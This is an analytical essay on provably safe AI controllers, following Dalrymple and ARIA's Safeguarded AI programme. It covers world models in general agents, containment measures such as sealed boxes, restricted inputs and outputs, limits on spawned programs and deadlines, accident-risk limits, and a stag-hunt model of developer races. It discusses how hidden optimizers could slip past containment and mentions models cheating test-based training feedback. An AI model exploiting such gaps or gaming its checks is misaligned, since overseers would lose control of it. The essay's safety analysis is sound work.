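Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide range of multi-step goals must have an internal model of the world. A controller that general therefore can't avoid the problem by relying on habit alone, without a model to plan with.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them under each action don't change. The agent always knows which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. It receives goals with up to n sub-goals, such as reaching certain states in a given order. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

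Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

We give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. To learn how often an hour at full load makes a warm transformer hot, for example, we could offer one goal that is met if this happens at most three times in ten attempts and another that is met if it happens more often. A competent agent will pursue the goal that is more likely to be met. Repeating the test with other numbers in place of three gradually reveals the probability.

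For a transition with a true probability of 50%, the largest possible errors are:

| Sub-goals in the longest goals | Agent falls at most 10% short of the best | Agent falls at most 90% short of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

An agent whose success rate is 90% below the best possible on goals with 1,001 sub-goals must have learned about as much as one that is only 10% below on goals with 101. A low bar for success therefore does little to keep a world model out of a controller that handles long tasks, and shortening the tasks does much more. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step without its choices revealing anything about the environment's transition probabilities, so such an agent doesn't need a world model.

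This matters for hidden optimizers because an accurate world model is useful for any well-defined objective. A general agent that acquired an unwanted goal would already have much of the knowledge needed to pursue it.

The result might also help verifiers. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting world models from capable agents for safety methods that need one, including guaranteed-safe AI. In a test environment with 20 states and five actions, the extracted model was accurate on average even though the agents failed completely at some goals. But the theorem allows large relative errors for rare events. If an overload has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a model extracted from an agent that falls 10% short on goals with 101 sub-goals could be off by about 15 times that probability. The agent would have to handle goals with over 2 million sub-goals to guarantee an error of at most a tenth of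 the true probability. An extracted model might therefore describe ordinary operation well but be useless for estimating the risk of a blackout.

The theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent's goals are. It also assumes that the agent can observe everything relevant, whereas a grid controller can't observe the inside of a transformer. The theorem applies only to agents that accept many different goals. A controller with one fixed task may or may not contain a world model, and the theorem doesn't apply to it even if it has to meet a higher performance standard.

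### Keeping optimizers out of the deployed system

Dalrymple now favors narrow tasks. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, he describes keeping a powerful AI system in a sealed container, where it produces software for use outside. The software may include neural networks, but only small ones that each do one thing, so that people can check them. His interviewer doubted that anyone could prove much about even a small network. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. But in 2023 they wrote that verification worked only in simple environments for controllers that act repeatedly over time.

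A small controller can still be an optimizer, since a route-finding program can be very short. Restricting the controller's inputs and outputs is a more useful safeguard than keeping it small. A controller that reads only voltages and sets only a battery's output may search for the best setting, but it can't start another program or contact anyone.

For controllers that do build things, the specification has to cover what they build. Dalrymple imagines an AI-run factory that produces other factories, which make protective equipment for a pandemic. The verifier would have to show that the robots make only masks and not, for instance, drones. On the grid, designers could require every program the controller starts to pass the same verifier. The requirement would also have to apply to any programs those programs start, or an unverified optimizer could appear one step later.

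Deadlines have a similar weakness. A deadline in the controller's reward gives the controller a reason to stop, but it doesn't stop anything the controller leaves running. If the specification covers one week, the controller can start a program on Friday that does damage the following Tuesday without violating the specification. Designers could require that nothing the controller started is still running at the end of the week, which is feasible for software but harder for a factory or a signed contract.

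Kolly and Segerie describe further limits. The top-level policy might run for a week, while the agents it trains run for only a minute, each confined to one part of the environment. Several policies might have to agree before the system acts, as with triple-redundant computers in aircraft. Requiring agreement protects against separate faults, but not against a goal that all the policies learned from the same training data.

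These measures still let the contained AI system choose which acceptable controller to hand over. The uniqueness requirement in ARIA's 2025 call would remove that choice, and Dalrymple would meet it by adding dozens of tiebreakers if necessary. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly account for 5% to 12% of GDP.

A unique answer could itself be an optimizer. If the cheapest controller in the model is a program that searches for ways to cut costs, the AI system must return that program. To prevent this, designers have to restrict what counts as an answer, for example by accepting only a table of power levels for the coming week.

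## How safe and how good must a controller be when rivals are unconstrained?

Designers who use a performance bar must choose p, the highest violation probability they will accept, and b, the performance that counts as good enough, before they search for a controller. If p is too low and b too high, no controller passes. A grid company without competitors could choose both by considering its own customers and costs. But if a rival earns more with an AI system that has no guarantee, the company has a reason to raise b, and perhaps p as well.

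### Violation probabilities in other industries

In their guidance for large aircraft, American and European regulators limit the probability of each type of catastrophic failure to about one in a billion per flight hour. Nuclear engineers usually set limits per year, and a common limit on the probability of severe damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 per year.

The aircraft limit is much stricter than the nuclear figure for a single type of failure, but less strict for the whole aircraft. A system that only just met the limit would have about a 1 in 114,000 chance of failing catastrophically in a year of continuous flying. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 such types of failure, which brings the combined chance to about 1 in 1,100. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for a grid controller is equally ambiguous until designers decide whether it covers each hazard separately or all of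 them together.

Societal risk curves also account for how many people an accident kills. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has treated an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it is once in 50,000 years for an accident that kills 500 people, and once in 800 billion years for one that kills all eight billion. No proof could support such a figure, because the chance that the world model is wrong is far larger.

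AI developers have not agreed on a comparable figure. As of 2026, the leading companies' safety policies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how likely it is to cause harm. ARIA has concentrated on how stakeholders should choose a limit, and Ammann wants the people affected by those choices to see them as legitimate.

In an appendix to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), Dalrymple models competition between AI developers. He assumes that a safe design has a 0.6% chance of an accident that destroys everything of value, but gives no derivation for the figure. Spread over ten years, this is about 1 in 1,700 per year, which is six times the nuclear limit even though the accident would be much worse.

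### Why the period matters

A controller's small risk of a violation accumulates when its owners keep renewing the deployment. If the risk is 1% per deployment and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 deployments is about 63%.

Kolly and Segerie suggest a week as a possible limit for the top-level policy in Dalrymple's plan. Weekly renewals add up as follows:

| Limit for each week | Chance of a violation within a year | Chance of a violation within ten years |
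|---|---|---|
| 1% | 41% | 99.5% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |

To keep the total over ten years at 0.6%, the limit for each week would have to be about 1 in 86,000.

The risks may not be independent. Suppose the 1% is the probability engineers assign to a transformer being old. If it is old, the first deployment fails; otherwise, all 100 are safe. The total risk then stays at 1% however often the owners renew. But if at most one of the 100 deployments can fail, the total risk can reach 100%. A regulator who knows only the limit per deployment can't infer the total, so the regulator should set a limit for the whole period of use.

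### A game between two developers

For b, Dalrymple's appendix asks how much value a safe design must deliver before rivals would agree to use it. Two players, which could be countries or companies, each choose between a safe design and a mainstream one. Winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be aligned is worth 1 to the winner, and an accident is worth 0 to both players. He also assumes that:

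- Mainstream AI causes an accident with probability 50%, compared with 0.6% for a safe design.
- A player who loses to aligned mainstream AI keeps 10% of the winner's value.
- A player who loses to a safe design keeps 99%, because the winner would share the benefits.
- Players who choose the same design are equally likely to win, but a safe player beats a mainstream one only 5% of the time.

A safe design delivers a fraction α of the value of mainstream AI. Restraint lasts for T years, during which the players keep only a share α₀ of the value that unconstrained AI would have produced. After that the dangerous period is over and they receive the full value. If γ is the value today of a pound received in a year's time, then

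α = γᵀ + α₀(1 − γᵀ).

ARIA uses a discount rate of 5.33%, the US federal funds rate at the time, so γ is 1/1.0533. With T at ten years, γᵀ is 0.595, so the years after the first ten account for 59.5% of the total value. With α₀ at 16.9%, α is 0.595 + 0.169 × 0.405, or about 66%. Elsewhere the thesis gives α₀ as 16.6%, and a text description of its main chart gives 20%. These differences hardly change α, which is 66% with the lower figure and 68% with the higher one.

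The expected payoffs follow directly:

- Both safe: 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.663 + 0.5 × 0.657) = 0.66
- Mainstream against safe: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 = 0.51
- Safe against mainstream: 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08
- Both mainstream: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.28

| A player's own choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is mainstream |
|---|---|---|
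| Safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If both players choose a safe design, neither gains by switching alone, since that player's payoff would fall from 0.66 to 0.51. This makes the pair of choices a *Nash equilibrium*. Both choosing mainstream AI is also an equilibrium, because again neither gains by switching alone. A game of this kind is a *stag hunt*, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

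At lower values of α, between about 28% and 51%, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which both players would prefer mutual restraint but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* illustrates this with a nuclear arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a country that has them alone can take 2 from its rival. Each country therefore does better by building, but when both build, each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had. Below 28%, Dalrymple's game is a *deadlock*, in which the players prefer racing to mutual restraint and so have no reason to negotiate.

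### How good the safe design has to be

According to Dalrymple, cooperation could become an equilibrium if the period of restraint were shorter than 15 years and safe AI kept more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value during it. The formula roughly supports this, but at exactly 15 years and 5%, α is 48.6% and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. If safe AI keeps 5% of the value, restraint can last at most about 14 years for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

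| Years of restraint | Smallest share of value that makes the game a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0% |
| 13 | 0% |
| 15 | 9% |
| 20 | 23% |
| 30 | 37% |

The zeros mean that mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium even if safe AI were worthless for 13 years. In this model, how long restraint lasts matters much more than how well safe AI performs during that time.

The duration of restraint is also very uncertain. In *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, even davidad gave the Open Agency Architecture only about a 30% chance of working in time. Suppose the plan has a 30% chance of ending restraint after ten years, and restraint otherwise never ends. With α₀ at 16.9%, the average α is then about 32%, so the players are again in a prisoner's dilemma.

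Better performance from safe AI also makes cooperation less dependent on trust, even where the cooperative equilibrium would exist without the improvement. A stag hunt has two equilibria, so each player has to guess what the other will do. With the payoffs above, a safe design is the better choice only if the rival is at least 57% likely to choose one too. That threshold would be 70% if safe AI were worthless during the ten years, and 41% if it kept half the value.

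Real races have more than two players, which increases the trust each player needs in its rivals. If five rivals are each 90% likely to show restraint, independently of one another, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

### How far the answer depends on the odds of an accident

The model's most influential assumption is probably the 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI. ARIA calls this "minimally confident". The reasoning is that a forecaster who knows nothing should choose the probability that is least far from both certainty of an accident and certainty that none will happen. This is a rule for expressing ignorance, not an estimate of the risk, and players who believe the risk is lower will see a different game. With ten years of restraint, safe AI would have to keep the following shares of value:

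| Chance of an accident with mainstream AI | Smallest share of value that makes the game a stag hunt |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0% |
| 40% | 3% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 5% | 90% |

If safe AI keeps 16.9% of the value, players have to believe the risk is above about 34%. ARIA also tests a discount rate of 1%, at which α rises to 92% and a risk of about 9% is enough. Governments that care about the distant future therefore have more reason to cooperate than investors who want a return within a few years. At very low accident odds, the game can become a deadlock, which in Dalrymple's model requires α to be below about 56%. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also finds that a deadlock can occur at very low accident odds in its own model.

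In Kolly and Segerie's account of his plan, Dalrymple writes that the argument depends on decision-makers believing the race carries a nontrivial chance of catastrophe even for the winner. He is more optimistic than some that many already believe this. But "nontrivial" is too weak a condition for these payoffs. A government that put the risk at 10% would have good reason to worry, but under the standard assumptions it would still gain by racing against a rival that showed restraint.

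How much the winner shares matters almost as much. If a player who lost to a safe design got 10% of the winner's value instead of 99%, the necessary α would rise from 51% to about 88%, and the example with 66% would become a prisoner's dilemma. Players would have to believe the promise to share the benefits before they had a reason to show restraint.

The game is a poor guide to an acceptable p, however. With α at 66% and mainstream AI at a 50% risk, mutual restraint would remain an equilibrium until the safe design's accident probability reached about 24%. Two players could rationally agree on a design that almost any regulator would reject, because each is comparing it with something worse. The people who bear the risk may not have chosen either option, which is a strong reason to let them set the limit, as ARIA proposes, instead of deriving it from what rivals would accept.

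### What guarantees have cost so far

The share α₀ combines how much of AI's value comes from tasks that engineers can verify with how well verified systems do those tasks.

Formally verified software gives some evidence about performance. In 2009, Xavier Leroy reported that programs compiled with CompCert, a C compiler he had proved correct, ran about 12% slower than programs compiled with the standard compiler GCC at its second optimization level. That slowdown is small enough for many safety-critical systems. The proof effort can be a much greater burden than the lost speed. The original proof of the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years for some 8,700 lines of C. Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with a system's size, and she expects AI to change this.

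How much performance a controller gives up for safety depends heavily on the method. In the earlier examples, the safety margin on a power line and the share of a delivery drone's choices that a shield allowed each varied at least threefold. In both cases, the loss came partly from crude knowledge or methods, which engineers can improve.

ARIA's own projects don't yet provide a comparable figure. The team behind one of them, SAILS, has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA says the team wants to reduce costs and deliver more drugs on time, but reports no comparison between a system with a guarantee and one without. The planned comparison with uncertified baselines was part of the machine-learning work that ARIA cancelled.

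Dalrymple estimates that tasks people could specify very tightly make up 5% to 12% of GDP. If AI's value were spread across the economy in the same way, and verified systems were 12% less productive at those tasks, α₀ would be roughly between 4% and 11%. With the appendix's other assumptions, restraint could last between about 14 and 15½ years. Dalrymple's threshold of 5% is therefore not absurdly optimistic, but players would give up around nine-tenths of AI's value for more than a decade.

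Critics doubt that anyone would accept this. One of Kolly and Segerie's main criticisms is the high "alignment tax", the added burden of making AI safe. They expect that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. A commenter on their post thought that building and running a provably safe robot factory was about the least that useful AI should be able to manage, but found it quite implausible that anyone could do so by this method. The commenter also doubted that accepting this burden would be politically feasible, even if the technical work succeeded.

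The factory is a hard test for b because it can fail in two ways. Engineers may be unable to specify harm for machines that make other machines, and then no performance is high enough. Or they may be able to specify it only with margins so wide that an ordinary factory produces far more. Dalrymple addresses the second problem by requiring a safe system to be "an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives", and he suggested starting with fields such as grid control, where AI is already kept out because it is unreliable. A verified controller in those fields competes with cautious human operators, which is a much easier standard to meet.

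### When a rival's performance becomes the bar

A performance target based on existing practice stays fixed. If operators run the grid for £1 million a day, many controllers could meet a target of £950,000. But if the target is based on rivals' results, it gets harder to meet whenever they improve, and rivals who maximize will improve as long as they can.

Raising the bar removes the protection gradually. In the example of 10,000 dispatch plans, a random draw from the 2,000 that cleared the original bar ruined the transformer 0.5% of the time. If competition raises the bar until only the best ten plans pass, the draw is certain to ruin it, just as a maximizer would, even though the controller still follows the same satisficing rule.

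Allowing a company to spend slightly more than its rival doesn't necessarily let it choose a safe plan. Suppose the rival uses the wind plan, which costs £880,000 a day and is slowly damaging its transformer. If the company must stay within 5% of the rival's costs, its limit is £924,000. That rules out the harmless gas plan, which costs £930,000, but still allows the harmful wind plan. A 10% allowance would raise the limit to £968,000 and admit the gas plan. Until the transformer fails, the rival's costs look like evidence of what a well-run grid can achieve.

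If a rival ignores the safety specification, its costs may be lower than those of any controller that passes the verifier. The company then has to accept the loss, leave the market or relax p. Maximizing within the safety limit doesn't avoid this choice, but it makes the cost gap as small as possible. This is the best competitive argument for a free optimizer behind a shield, because companies are under less pressure to abandon verification when it costs them less.

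Competitive pressure depends on the market. A national grid usually has one operator, so its customers can't leave for a cheaper one. A trading firm that is slightly slower than its competitors may earn nothing. Satisficing is more realistic where the loser still does well, as in Dalrymple's assumption that the loser of a race between safe designs keeps 99%.

### Whether agreed standards can fix the bar

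Defenders of satisficing can reply that society often stops companies from competing by cutting safety. No airline can lower its fares by flying uncertified aircraft, because the same rules apply to all airlines. If every grid company had to meet the same p, none would lose business to a competitor that took more risk.

A common p wouldn't stop companies from optimizing past a performance bar, though, because certified companies would still compete on cost and each would search for the cheapest controller that passed. Any hazard missing from their world models would then threaten all of them, especially if they used the same model. To preserve satisficing, the standard would have to limit the reward for extra performance or regulate how companies choose a controller. A regulator could let a grid company keep savings only up to £50,000 a day, or require it to draw its plan using a public random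 number. An inspector could check the draw much more easily than how hard a company had searched.

International rules are harder to enforce. Dalrymple hoped that the programme's tools would become a global system through which rivals could check certificates from each other's AI systems against agreed norms. This would supply some of the trust that a stag hunt requires. But a valid certificate doesn't show that a rival is running the certified system, or that it has no other system elsewhere. Ammann lists confirming that the certified system is the one running among the programme's open challenges, along with proving compliance without revealing secrets. She also notes that a proof has value only if other parties will rely on it.

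The political prospects have worsened too. Dalrymple's 2023 roadmap, which Kolly and Segerie published, called for commitments from AI laboratories by 2028 and an international consortium by 2029. By May 2026, Ammann thought a timely international consensus less likely. For now, agreed standards could plausibly set the requirements for controllers within a country or a regulated industry, but not between states racing to build the most powerful AI.

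Some uses need no agreement among rivals. A formally verified firewall, which Dalrymple has proposed as a demonstration, has to block attacks and carry traffic fast enough for the power station it protects. Extra speed is worth little, and a rival's faster firewall doesn't make it inadequate. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple also says that AI companies may adopt the programme's tools for their own benefit, because feedback from a proof-checker is much harder for a model to cheat during training than feedback from a set of tests. If he is right, competition could make proofs easier to produce, though it would also give the companies stronger optimizers to use with those proofs.
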